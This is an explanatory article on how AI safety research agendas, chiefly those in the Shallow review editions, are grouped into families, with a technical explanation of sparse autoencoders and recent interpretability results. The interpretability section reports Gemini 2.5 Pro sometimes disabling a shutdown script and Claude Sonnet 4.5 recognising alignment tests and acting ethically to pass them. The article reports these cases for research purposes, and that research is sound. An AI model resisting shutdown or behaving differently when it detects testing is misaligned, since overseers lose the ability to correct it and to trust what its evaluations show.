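# How AI safety research agendas are grouped into families

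## Research agendas and the reviews that list them

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, especially harm that nobody intended. This is difficult partly because developers train a large neural network on text, and then on feedback about its answers, instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They have to test the resulting language model to learn what it will do. It may flatter its users or follow an instruction in a way that the person who gave it would have hated. Many in the field worry most that a model will behave well under test while pursuing some other aim. Research approaches vary widely, from analysing what the parts of trained models compute to proving theorems about agents that do not exist yet.

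The meaning of "alignment", the field's central word, is unsettled. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reprints a complaint by Grietzer and Jha, who would retire the word because people use it for at least six different aims, from preventing a takeover by AI agents to getting a system to solve the problem its user specified. So people make lists of who is doing what. The Shallow review has appeared annually since 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked web forums where much of the field publishes. Gavin, who signed the first edition with only his first name, gave a practical reason for it, which was that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. Older maps were out of date, and the field had no common record of what people had abandoned and what they had only renamed.

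Agendas do get renamed. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to that edition, has a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead. It includes debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, with a note that debate by then went by another name. By 2025 it was back in the main list as "debate".

### What makes something an agenda

LessWrong's index page *Research Agendas* uses "research agenda" in its ordinary sense, to mean a statement of what a person or group is working on, or thinks others should work on. One of its examples is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which has been written down and given a name.

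Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses "agenda" more loosely, for a line of work that may run through many papers and several organisations, whether or not anyone wrote a plan for it. It gives three grounds for treating such work as one agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Any one of these is enough, so two groups can share an agenda when they have only a technique in common, as can colleagues who use different techniques under one leader.

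A research agenda is larger than a single paper. Arb Research lists 18 papers and posts under unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Agendas do not match teams one to one either. Anthropic alone has thirteen safety teams in the 2025 list, while the entry for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, includes Redwood Research (a non-profit laboratory), the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

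AI control also shows an agenda taking shape. Gavin's 2023 review had two entries for it, both centred on people at Redwood. The first covered tests of a deployment plan in which the tester secretly swaps in a model built to misbehave. The second covered the filters and monitors that surround a model in use. A Redwood researcher commented that he saw evaluation and technique as parts of one methodology. Two years later, AI control had a single entry that listed five organisations.

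A method can also belong to more than one agenda. Activation engineering, for example, alters the numbers inside a running network to change its output. Gavin listed it under both interpretability, because it can test a theory of what those numbers represent, and control, because it can push a model towards better behaviour. Finally, a problem is something that might go wrong, and many agendas can address the same one. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify.

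Agendas differ greatly in how much anyone directs them. Arb Research places Anthropic's Circuits work among the most tightly directed, as a recognisable programme at one company to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. At the other extreme is "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model by optimising its output, for instance by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The reviewers call it leaderless and "unselfconscious", and presumably few of the people doing it would say they were following an agenda. They estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on it "in some sense".

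The reviewers worked out the entry's theory of change (the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer) by asking what one would have to believe for the approach to succeed, for example that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. The 2024 edition labels this theory "imputed" and the entry a "non-agenda", but keeps the entry in the list. Leaving it out would omit most of what the large companies do.

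The 2024 reviewers call an agenda "an odd unit". A count of agendas gives a two-person project the same weight as a workforce of hundreds. What counts as an agenda has also changed between editions. In 2024 many entries essentially described a single group, such as the interpretability start-up Leap or the research organisation Timaeus. For 2025 Arb Research made the list "less charisma-based" and organised it more by type of solution. A group can therefore lose its entry even if all its members are still working.

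### Partitions, trees and overlapping groups

A partition puts each item in exactly one group, so the group sizes add up to the total number of items. For example, Arb Research divides the 18 outputs under unlearning into one software framework, five mostly black-box works (which use only a model's inputs and outputs), eight mostly white-box works (which use its internal weights and activations) and four interventions before or during the first stage of training.

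In a tree, each item belongs to one heading, and each heading to one broader heading. The paper *Gradient Routing* is under "pre-training interventions", which is under unlearning, which is under black-box safety, one of the review's top-level families. Eight mostly white-box works in the same branch also fall under black-box safety, because the tree keeps all of unlearning in one family.

When groups overlap, an item can appear in every group it fits. In the 2025 list, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, appears both among the "redteams" (deliberate attacks on current models) and among miscellaneous evaluations. These two groups have 57 and 20 outputs, but together they contain fewer than 77 distinct works because that paper is in both.

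The Shallow review has never fully settled on one of these forms. In 2023, Gavin tried to assign each piece of work to one cluster, but he conceded that the categories overlapped substantially and told readers they probably wouldn't like his partition. He also included a section for laboratories that pursue many approaches at once, which he found awkward in a taxonomy based on topics. In 2024, much of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", and the reviewers wondered whether they had chosen the wrong headings or whether a tree was the wrong structure. The 2025 edition is still a tree, but people and papers can appear in several places, so the website's *Methodology* page describes it as "not a dumb partition". Calculating each family's share of the work therefore requires removing the repeats first.

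### How the reviewers fill in an entry

Every agenda gets a short form. The one for unlearning is unusually complete.

| Field | What it records | Unlearning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The work in a sentence or two | Remove chosen information, capabilities or behaviours from a trained model |
| Theory of change | How the work should make AI safer | Erase dangerous knowledge after training, more cheaply than by retraining |
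| Approach and target case | The kind of research, and how hard a version of the alignment problem it is for | Cognitive and engineering; pessimistic |
| Problems | Which standard alignment problems success would help with | Three |
| Names | Some of the people involved | 16 |
| Critiques | Published objections | One, on weak evaluations |
| Funders | Who pays | Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, two government institutes, companies |
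| Estimated FTEs | Full-time equivalents | 10–50 |
| Outputs | Papers and posts from the period | 18 |

Some of these fields are much more reliable than others. Readers can check whether a paper exists, but the reviewers describe the approach, target case and problems as their best guess. The staff estimates are very wide. For unlearning, the top of the range is five times the bottom, and the range is 2 to 20 in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Where researchers have commented, the entry may partly reflect their own account. The leader of a small theory group wrote under the 2024 edition that his work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case" and that he would put its staff at two. The reviewers changed the entry to match.

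The format of the entries also changes from year to year. In 2023 each entry had a line for five criteria for judging whether an organisation deserves trust, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk. Gavin left the criteria unscored to remind readers how little they know about each other, and the next edition dropped them as clutter. The 2023 and 2024 editions gave funding figures where the reviewers could find them, but the 2025 edition names funders without collating amounts.

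How work gets into the list at all has become more systematic. In 2023 Gavin required only that he had heard of the work and that at least one person had recently been doing it. The 2024 reviewers searched conferences and preprints too, but described their test for inclusion as "vibes". For 2025, as the *Methodology* page sets out, the team began by hand and, at around 300 links, built software to go on. They gathered:

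- every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and those on LessWrong under "AI"
- other people's link collections, conference pages and a year of Twitter

A language model then discarded irrelevant links and proposed an agenda for each of the rest. It systematically missed things, so people went through the filtered links again by hand and reclassified them. The word "alignment" had also brought in unrelated papers on sequence alignment. The team based the headings on the previous year's list and its own judgement, with much splitting and merging. It also tried having AI regroup the papers from the bottom up, but the results were poor.

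The page gives differing figures for how many links the reviewers collected and kept. One passage gives more than 2,000 collected and about 700 kept, while others give more than 3,000 collected and about 800 in the finished review. The figures may describe different stages of the work. By either count, the reviewers discarded most of the links they found.

Ten friends in the field then read a draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, the team asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. There is no record of how many replied, though the acknowledgements name more than thirty people. Readers catch more errors after publication, including some invented paper titles in one 2025 entry.

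"Shallow" is a fair description of these reviews. The reviewers say that they are specialists in almost none of the work, and that they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. The redteaming entry has 57 outputs, so two hours allows about two minutes for each. That is enough time to place a paper under a heading, but hardly enough to judge whether its result holds.

The project has had modest funding. Gavin wrote the 2023 edition without funding, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended a $5,000 grant to Arb Research for an update. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for the 2025 edition and supports many of the agendas in the list. This connection could bias the review, though the risk is limited because the review does not rank agendas.

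### Growth and scope

The review had about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the rise both to a growing field and to a more thorough search. It elsewhere puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into 288 in two years, so most of the increase probably comes from the more thorough search. Before the 2024 edition, one reader objected that the length of the list fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed that they should stop compiling it, but they printed a warning that "activity is not the same as progress".

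The list covers technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. Gavin had wanted to list only alignment work, until people pointed out that this would exclude most of what researchers in the field do, including evaluations. The 2025 edition leaves out misuse of AI by people, policy and strategy, society's resilience, AI rights, general tests of capability, and products close to policy, such as technical standards and highly secured data centres. It also omits most work on capability restraint (holding back what AI systems can do), although the reviewers count restraint as part of AI safety in principle.

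The list's boundary is not always strict. The list includes unlearning, whose theory of change begins with knowledge of virology and hacking, which is dangerous largely because people could misuse it. Other surveys set different boundaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, has sections on downstream impact and on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

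The reviews also miss unpublished work, and nobody outside can tell how much of it there is. The reviewers use only public information, mostly papers and blog posts, and leave out the private documents that circulate among researchers. They try to include early and half-formed ideas but admit that they mostly fail, so the reviews mainly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. According to the 2024 edition, using the agenda as a unit excludes "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". Academics who use other words for similar work are also easy to miss, and Arb Research cautions that the absence of a paper or a person is not strong evidence against their relevance.

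Neither a 2026 edition nor a continuously updated version appears to have come out by early October 2026. The three editions so far appeared in late November or December, so another annual one would not be due yet. A commenter on the latest edition, apparently one of its authors, wrote that the team was "thinking of making it real-time rather than annual". The newest headings are still those of December 2025, which Arb Research describes as specific to that year and needing to be adapted for the next.

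## The seven families and the groupings behind them

Most of the work in the Shallow review fits into at least one of seven families. Each family has a one-sentence test of membership:

- Understanding models: the work sets out to learn how a trained model behaves, what it computes, or how training made it that way.
- Control: the work aims to make a trained model behave as intended.
- Safer architectures: the work would build AI differently, so that safety follows from the design.
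- Data: the work makes a model safer through the material it learns from.
- Scalable oversight: the work develops ways, usually with AI help, to supervise systems whose output people cannot check unaided.
- Theory: the work produces concepts, definitions or proofs about AI systems, including systems that nobody has built.
- Sociotechnical work: the work treats an AI together with its users, institutions and other AIs as the thing to make safe.

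Control in this sense is much broader than AI control, which is a single agenda within the family.

The tests sort agendas by different properties, so one agenda can pass several. The tests for understanding and control use the purpose of the work, the test for data uses what the researchers change, the test for theory uses the kind of result they produce, and the test for sociotechnical work uses the size of the system they consider. Synthetic data for alignment, for example, trains better-behaved models on critiques and preferences written by AI. It counts as data because it supplies training material, and as control because it changes how a model behaves. It also has a claim to be scalable oversight, because its theory of change is that models can supply the feedback that people cannot provide in sufficient quantity.

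### Where the seven come from

No published review appears to use exactly these seven headings. The Shallow review does not use them in any edition or on its website. An exact match may still exist, since *Methodology* lists 18 other efforts to map the field, including academic surveys, a funder's request for proposals and a directory of organisations. The seven are best understood as a combination of headings from several reviews.

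Four of the seven families come almost unchanged from the Shallow review. Understanding and control were the first two headings in 2023 and 2024, named "understand existing models" and "control the thing". Theory has been a heading in all three editions. Safer architectures corresponds to "safety by design" in 2024 and "safety by construction" in 2025.

Scalable oversight has a less direct origin. In 2023 and 2024 it was a subheading of "make AI solve it", which covered any use of models to help solve the safety problem. Gavin admitted in 2023 that he found scalable oversight hard to separate from the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, presumably because both would let people check what a model is really doing. The entries on debate were in a neighbouring subsection for adversarial methods, although debate is meant to help a judge supervise systems that know more than the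 judge does. In 2024 some debate papers were also listed as outputs of scalable oversight.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, defines scalable oversight more broadly, as ensuring alignment when people cannot evaluate a system's outputs directly, or cannot do so in practice. Its examples are debate and weak-to-strong generalization. This definition is close to the test above, but scalable oversight is again a subheading. The author calls the taxonomy a rough attempt, probably biased towards the areas the author knows best.

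Data was not a top-level heading in any edition of the Shallow review. In 2025 "Better data" became a subsection of black-box safety, with five agendas:

- filtering harmful material out of the training text
- detecting examples that an attacker has planted there
- generating synthetic data
- improving the quality of human ratings
- "hyperstition studies", on whether stories about AI shape the AI systems that learn from them

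Data filtering fits oddly under "black-box" methods, because training text is filtered before there is a model to treat as a black box. The placement makes sense only if "black-box" means that nobody looks at the weights. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts data management under "model governance", where it covers the legality, diversity and quality of datasets. A separate data family brings together work that these reviews put under headings that aren't about data.

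The sociotechnical family's name most closely matches "Socio-Technical Factors", a section of the same taxonomy whose topics include fairness, user interface design, and systems that keep a person involved in decisions. The taxonomy describes these topics as relevant to safety but covers them only briefly because people associate them less with it. Most of the family's agendas come instead from "multi-agent first", a heading that Arb Research introduced in 2025 for work on groups of AIs, on institutions, and on whose values an AI should follow. This work includes game theory and social contracts, and the two sources overlap very little.

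### The headings from 2023 to 2025

The Shallow review had four headings for research in 2023, six in 2024 and seven in 2025. The table matches these headings to the seven families, but the matches are approximate, especially in the last column.

| Family | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety; evals; some of black-box safety |
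| Control | Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety; some of white-box safety |
| Safer architectures | No heading; agendas under theory and control | Safety by design; some agendas under control | Safety by construction |
| Data | No heading | No heading | "Better data", a subsection of black-box safety |
| Scalable oversight | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
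| Theory | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Sociotechnical work | Part of theory | Part of theory | Multi-agent first |
| None of the seven | Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

The 2025 edition also happens to have seven research headings, but they are not the same seven. Data is only a subsection there, and evals (tests of what models can do and tend to do) are a family. *Methodology* gives size as the reason for promoting evals, so at least one of the 2025 headings exists because of how much work there was to list. The section on companies is not one of the seven because it describes who does the work.

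A heading's meaning could change even when its name did not. In 2023 "control the thing" meant finding out how to affect a model's behaviour predictably. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes it as learning to "detect and quash misbehaviour", which is narrower and sounds more like AI control. The reviewers also said that year that the field was continuing to turn away from alignment and towards control. But the agendas under the heading did not narrow, and still included training models on people's preferences and getting AI to settle for a good enough result instead of the maximum.

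The row for safer architectures is less continuous than it looks. In 2024 the reviewers described "safety by design" as finding ways to avoid deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which nearly all current AI depends. The heading had one full entry, for the start-up Conjecture, which wanted to build powerful systems out of smaller programs that people could follow, and eventually to imitate part of human reasoning. A year later Arb Research described "safety by construction" as a search for assurances about a system's outputs by methods that still scale. None of the three agendas under that heading was Conjecture's. The only link between the two lists is a note in the 2024 edition that refers readers to parts of guaranteed-safe AI, which was then listed under the control family.

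The long "miscellaneous" heading made the 2024 reviewers doubt both their taxonomy and tree structures. It was long partly because they used it for organisations that pursue many research agendas at once, such as Google DeepMind's safety team and the UK's AI Security Institute. A better set of topics would not have helped classify these organisations.

Other entries suggest that the tree itself was the problem. One was a plan by a group that included Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud to automatically extract what a neural network had learned and then rebuild it in a form whose behaviour they could formally verify. The first step is about understanding models and the second is about building a safer architecture. A tree that gives each agenda one place must either split the plan in two or ignore half of it.

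The 2025 edition has no miscellaneous heading. Companies got their own section, and other leftovers moved down a level into entries such as "other interpretability", "other corrigibility" and "other evals". This tidies the top level, but the work in those entries is no easier to classify than before. *Methodology* mentions that richer structures than a tree "may be in the works".

### From control and understanding to black-box and white-box

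Until 2024, work on existing models was divided mainly into understanding them and controlling them. In 2025 Arb Research replaced this with a division between black-box and white-box work. *Methodology* says only that the team changed the structure "to accommodate shifts in the domain", without naming the shifts.

The entries suggest that the old division depended on the purpose of the research, and that purposes had begun to mix. The 2024 edition already acknowledged in a footnote that much interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a network, is in practice meant for interventions. The reviewers gave this as one reason for having no overall heading called "alignment".

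By 2025 the one-line descriptions of several agendas included both understanding models and controlling them. Work on model values aims to "analyse and control" the preferences that language models develop. Character training aims to map a model's possible personalities and shape them. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, hope to predict, detect and prevent it. The old headings separated the two purposes, so the reviewers would have had to list each of these agendas twice or choose one purpose arbitrarily. Arb Research put all three under black-box safety, which it subtitled "understand and control current model behaviour".

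Access to a model is also a more practical basis for sorting than purpose. A paper's methods section normally makes clear whether the researchers used a model's weights or activations, while the paper's purpose may be unstated, or the authors may claim several. This makes sorting by access easier for a small team with about 800 links to classify.

The new division is not strict, though. One black-box agenda, inference-time steering, includes changing a model's internal representations while it runs, which any ordinary definition would count as white-box work. The white-box heading includes both black-box and white-box lie detectors. The reviewers concede that their white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". They point to stronger ways of organising interpretability, including one from Google DeepMind, but did not find them useful for describing what people are doing. They similarly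 call "model psychology", the subsection that contains the three agendas above, a collection of things people happen to be doing.

The change makes the editions hard to compare. Black-box safety in 2025 includes the study of strange model behaviour, such as failures on particular odd words, which the 2024 edition listed under understanding. Activation engineering moved from control to white-box safety. A difference between the amount of "control" work in 2024 and the amount of "black-box" work in 2025 would therefore reflect the new boundary as well as any real change in research.

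### Relabelled work and changed work

An agenda can change its name or family while its researchers keep doing the same work. The clearest case is "prosaic alignment", the older name for what the Shallow review now calls iterative alignment. Gavin used the older name in 2023 because it was well established, though he preferred "blind output alignment". The 2024 reviewers dropped "prosaic", which sounds like a judgement on the work, because of a rule of thumb that the people covered by a name should be able to endorse it.

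A footnote to the 2024 edition adds a historical objection to the term "prosaic alignment". The term goes back to a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about aligning "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence built with roughly the techniques already in use. Christiano applied the adjective to the AI, and later writers transferred it to the alignment.

The research did not change with the name. The summaries in both editions list the same techniques, such as training on human ratings, in the same order, and both editions place the agenda in the control family. The reviewers kept "prosaic alignment" among the related terms, so readers who search for the old name will still find the entry.

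Three other changes are harder to judge, because the agendas moved between families.

#### Brain-like AGI

Steve Byrnes studies the parts of the human brain that give people social and moral instincts, in the hope that designers could build something similar into future AI. In 2023 the reviewers listed his work as "social-instinct AGI" under the "control" heading, in a subsection on getting AI to learn what people want. They at first left it out of the 2024 edition, but restored it under "control" after Byrnes mentioned the omission in a comment. In 2025 they listed it as "brainlike-AGI safety" and moved it to "safety by construction".

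This was almost entirely a change of label. The summary begins with the same sentence in all three editions, and Byrnes is the only researcher named in any of them. The theory of change, that training should reflect the rewards that actually drive human beings, is nearly identical. In 2025, Arb Research added that the kind of AI he has in mind is "a yet-to-be-invented variation" on a form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning systems learn from rewards, and in this form the system also plans with its own model of the world, while one part chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out.

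That phrase supports the move. If nobody has invented the AI yet, there is no trained model to control, and the work fits the test for safer architectures much better. It fits less well under the reviewers' heading of safety by construction, which they describe as a search for assurances about outputs, because knowing how human instincts work would not by itself assure anyone of what a machine will do.

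#### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI was grouped under theory in 2023, control in 2024 and safety by construction in 2025, though the usual account leaves out the 2023 grouping. That year it appeared as two separate entries in a subsection that Gavin called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". One was the Open Agency Architecture, associated with David Dalrymple ("davidad"), in which an AI helps to build a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand. People then state their preferences about the future, and a formal check confirms that the AI's plans respect them. The other was "provably safe systems", from Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, in which an AI must supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Gavin hoped the two would merge, and a year later the reviewers listed them together.

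The central idea has hardly changed in three years. In each edition, the theory of change includes a formal checker that stands between people and a potentially dangerous AI and lets through only the actions it can prove safe. Each edition notes as a strength that the plan does not require a way to extract knowledge hidden inside a model, and as a weakness that it requires a sound formal description of the world.

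The agenda did change in substance, but the important changes came before its latest move. The reviewers recorded them while it was still grouped under control. In the 2023 plan, people had to state preferences about whole futures, and verification was to be formal. By 2024, the reviewers noted that the checks were often probabilistic and less strict than a formal proof. Nora Ammann, who commented on the draft, explained that she usually thinks about which states of the world count as safe or unsafe. This approach requires less agreement, since people need only agree on what to rule out.

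In 2025 Arb Research gave the agenda two aims. The first is a process for getting trustworthy outputs, such as software, from AIs that people do not fully trust. The second is the checker, now called a gatekeeper. Neither aim fits safer architectures perfectly. A gatekeeper leaves the dangerous AI as it is and restricts what it can do, much as the monitors in AI control do. The guarantee comes from the design of the whole arrangement, so whether it counts as "safety by construction" depends on whether the phrase refers to the AI or the system around it. The 2024 reviewers had some reason to put the agenda under AI control, and their note under "safety by design" shows that they had also seen the argument for placing it there.

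#### Research on cooperation

Research on how AIs might cooperate, with each other and with people, changed the most. In 2023 and 2024 it had a subsection under theory called "understand cooperation". The 2024 version included two groups of game theorists. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to prevent conflicts between future AIs that could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues wanted advanced AI to use a form of game theory that favours cooperation. The subsection also had an entry on pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent more people's values in AI and to use AI to help people coordinate. The 2024 reviewers put this entry under theory but labelled its approach "engineering?", with the question mark.

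In 2025, Arb Research turned this subsection into a family of six agendas, under "multi-agent first". Part of the change is relabelling, as Conitzer and Oesterheld are now in "theory for aligning multiple AIs", which still uses game theory to predict how groups of AI agents will behave. But the aims have shifted somewhat. The summary describes predicting the collective behaviour of AIs and does not mention the Center's concern with extreme suffering. This may follow from the decision to define agendas by type of solution, since an entry shared by many organisations has to describe what they have in common rather than one organisation's reasons.

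The remaining agendas are new to the list. One develops tools for testing and auditing settings in which several AIs interact, and the reviewers class its approach as engineering and the study of behaviour. Others question whether a single AI with a goal is the right thing to align. "Aligning to context" would fit an AI to its role in good human practices instead of giving it a separate set of values. Its supporters claim that many classic alignment problems come from a mistake about what human values are. "Aligning what?" extends alignment to institutions that use AI and to whole economic or cultural systems.

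Another reason for the new heading is that traditional safety research mostly considered one idealised agent, whereas AI systems that act strategically may well first appear in a world that already contains many others. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to start from the group, whether they are proving a theorem about bargaining or building a tool for auditing agents. The 2024 edition grouped the game theorists by the kind of result they produce, and the 2025 edition groups them by the size of the system they study. Someone comparing only the two theory headings would therefore see Conitzer and Oesterheld disappear, although both are still in the list and still doing theory.

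## Understanding models, control and data

Understanding models, control and data are the families that mostly work with AI as companies build it now. Companies first train a model on large amounts of text (pretraining), then on example answers and feedback (post-training). Data work changes what the model learns from, often before pretraining starts. Control work begins once there is a model to correct. Researchers who want to understand models can study any stage without changing anything.

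### Understanding models

Researchers in this family try to find out what a trained model has learned and how it arrives at its answers. A company can inspect every weight in its own model, but it can't work out either of these from the billions of numbers alone.

Arb Research lists several ways to understand models better. Reverse engineering means breaking a network into parts that work together, called circuits, describing what each part computes, and testing the description by interfering with the part. Researchers use sparse coding to look for the separate concepts mixed together in a model's activations. Those who study learning dynamics watch for sudden changes in a model's structure during training, hoping to catch a dangerous capability as it forms. In model diffing, researchers compare a model before and after extra training. Most of the weights stay the same, so they can use slower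 methods to study the difference. Data attribution (tracing behaviour back to training examples) and evals also meet the criterion for this family.

Some of this work doesn't involve looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of a model that seemed to resist being switched off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down before it finished them, and it sometimes disabled the script that would have stopped it. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. The team didn't need the more elaborate methods they had planned to try if this failed.

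All of these agendas assume that people can describe what causes a model's behaviour, and that the description can be much shorter than the model itself. They also assume that a good description will still hold in situations nobody has tested.

#### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for just one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than the list has numbers, because each concept has its own direction (a pattern across the whole list) and only a few concepts are active at once.

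A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. In its basic form, it works as follows.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer. Call the activations at one token *x*.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of feature values, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). *W* and *b* are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
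3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of directions, *x̂* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*v*ₘ + *c*. Each *v* is a learned direction of length one, and *c* is a learned constant.
4. A loss function measures how badly the autoencoder did: *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).
5. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the average loss, and leaves the language model as it was.

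The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features and reconstructs the activations less accurately.

A toy example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose *x* is (3, 4), the constant is zero, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild *x* perfectly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the explanation with one feature. Using 4.95 of the third direction is very slightly better than using 5, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises.

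Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. They collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or another language model suggests a label. They can test the label by raising or lowering the feature's activation inside the language model and observing what changes. The loss does not measure meaning, so a feature can improve the reconstruction without matching any concept a person would recognise.

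Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to regret measuring progress by how low they could get the error for a given number of active features. They admit that nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a small remaining error meant for safety. They learned more by using the features for specific tasks. They expected a classifier built on a few features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it generally did not. Results on unlearning were also poor. Sparse autoencoders did help people discover things they had not thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, or a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team gave the method lower priority but did not call it useless.

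#### Full reverse engineering or pragmatic interpretability

Partly because of this experience, in 2025 Nanda's team gave up its hope of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Introducing an interview with Nanda that year, Robert Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

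*Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) defines the new agenda by its use of lightweight tools on concrete safety problems. Researchers pick a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards a larger goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting, and develop new ones only when those fail.

The pragmatists' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it, which raised the rate to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed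 the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate could be higher. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. Sparse autoencoders had not beaten it, despite years of work on them.

One reader of the pragmatists' post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The reader also worried that much of the safety field was no longer attempting work that could solve misalignment. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from piecemeal improvements, and that a person can expect large reductions in risk without expecting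 a solution.

Nanda and colleagues concede that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think open-ended work already attracts more people than it should, because researchers enjoy it. They recommend checking after about two weeks whether a line of research is making progress. That seems very short for basic science, though they allow longer when experiments are slow.

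*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a different target. It calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to a hybrid that keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by a chosen downstream metric. The pragmatists had anticipated some of this danger. They note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. They recommend continually looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks and replacing any that stop tracking the goal, though this depends on someone noticing when that happens.

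Neither side claims it can certify that a model is safe by reading its internals. The pragmatists want interpretability to supply evidence that behavioural tests cannot, and the Sonnet audit is a good example of this. Their critics can fairly reply that the audit fixed only one test of one model.

#### Reading unspoken words in Claude

A result from July 2026 is hard to assign to either camp. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate processes outside awareness, while a small shared "workspace" holds whatever a person can report and reason about. They looked for something with a similar function in Claude.

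Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, measures what a set of activations inclines the model to say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, later token) / ∂*h*(this layer, this token)

Here *h* is the activations, and *J* is a table of numbers that translates one layer's activations into their typical effect at the end of the model. The model's last step turns that effect into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is ready to output at some point, even if it never does. Averaging across prompts removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt.

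In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" scored highly in the lens. The researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", left the rest of the activations alone, and the model answered "Rugby". When they repeated this across fourteen categories, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

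This shows that the lens finds directions that affect speech, which is what it was built to find. In a more demanding test, the team asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded its whole representation of that concept, and split the recording into the part that a combination of up to 16 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variation, but the swap succeeded in 59% of trials when the team used that part alone, against 5% when they used the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when they also prevented it from affecting the lens directions later in the network.

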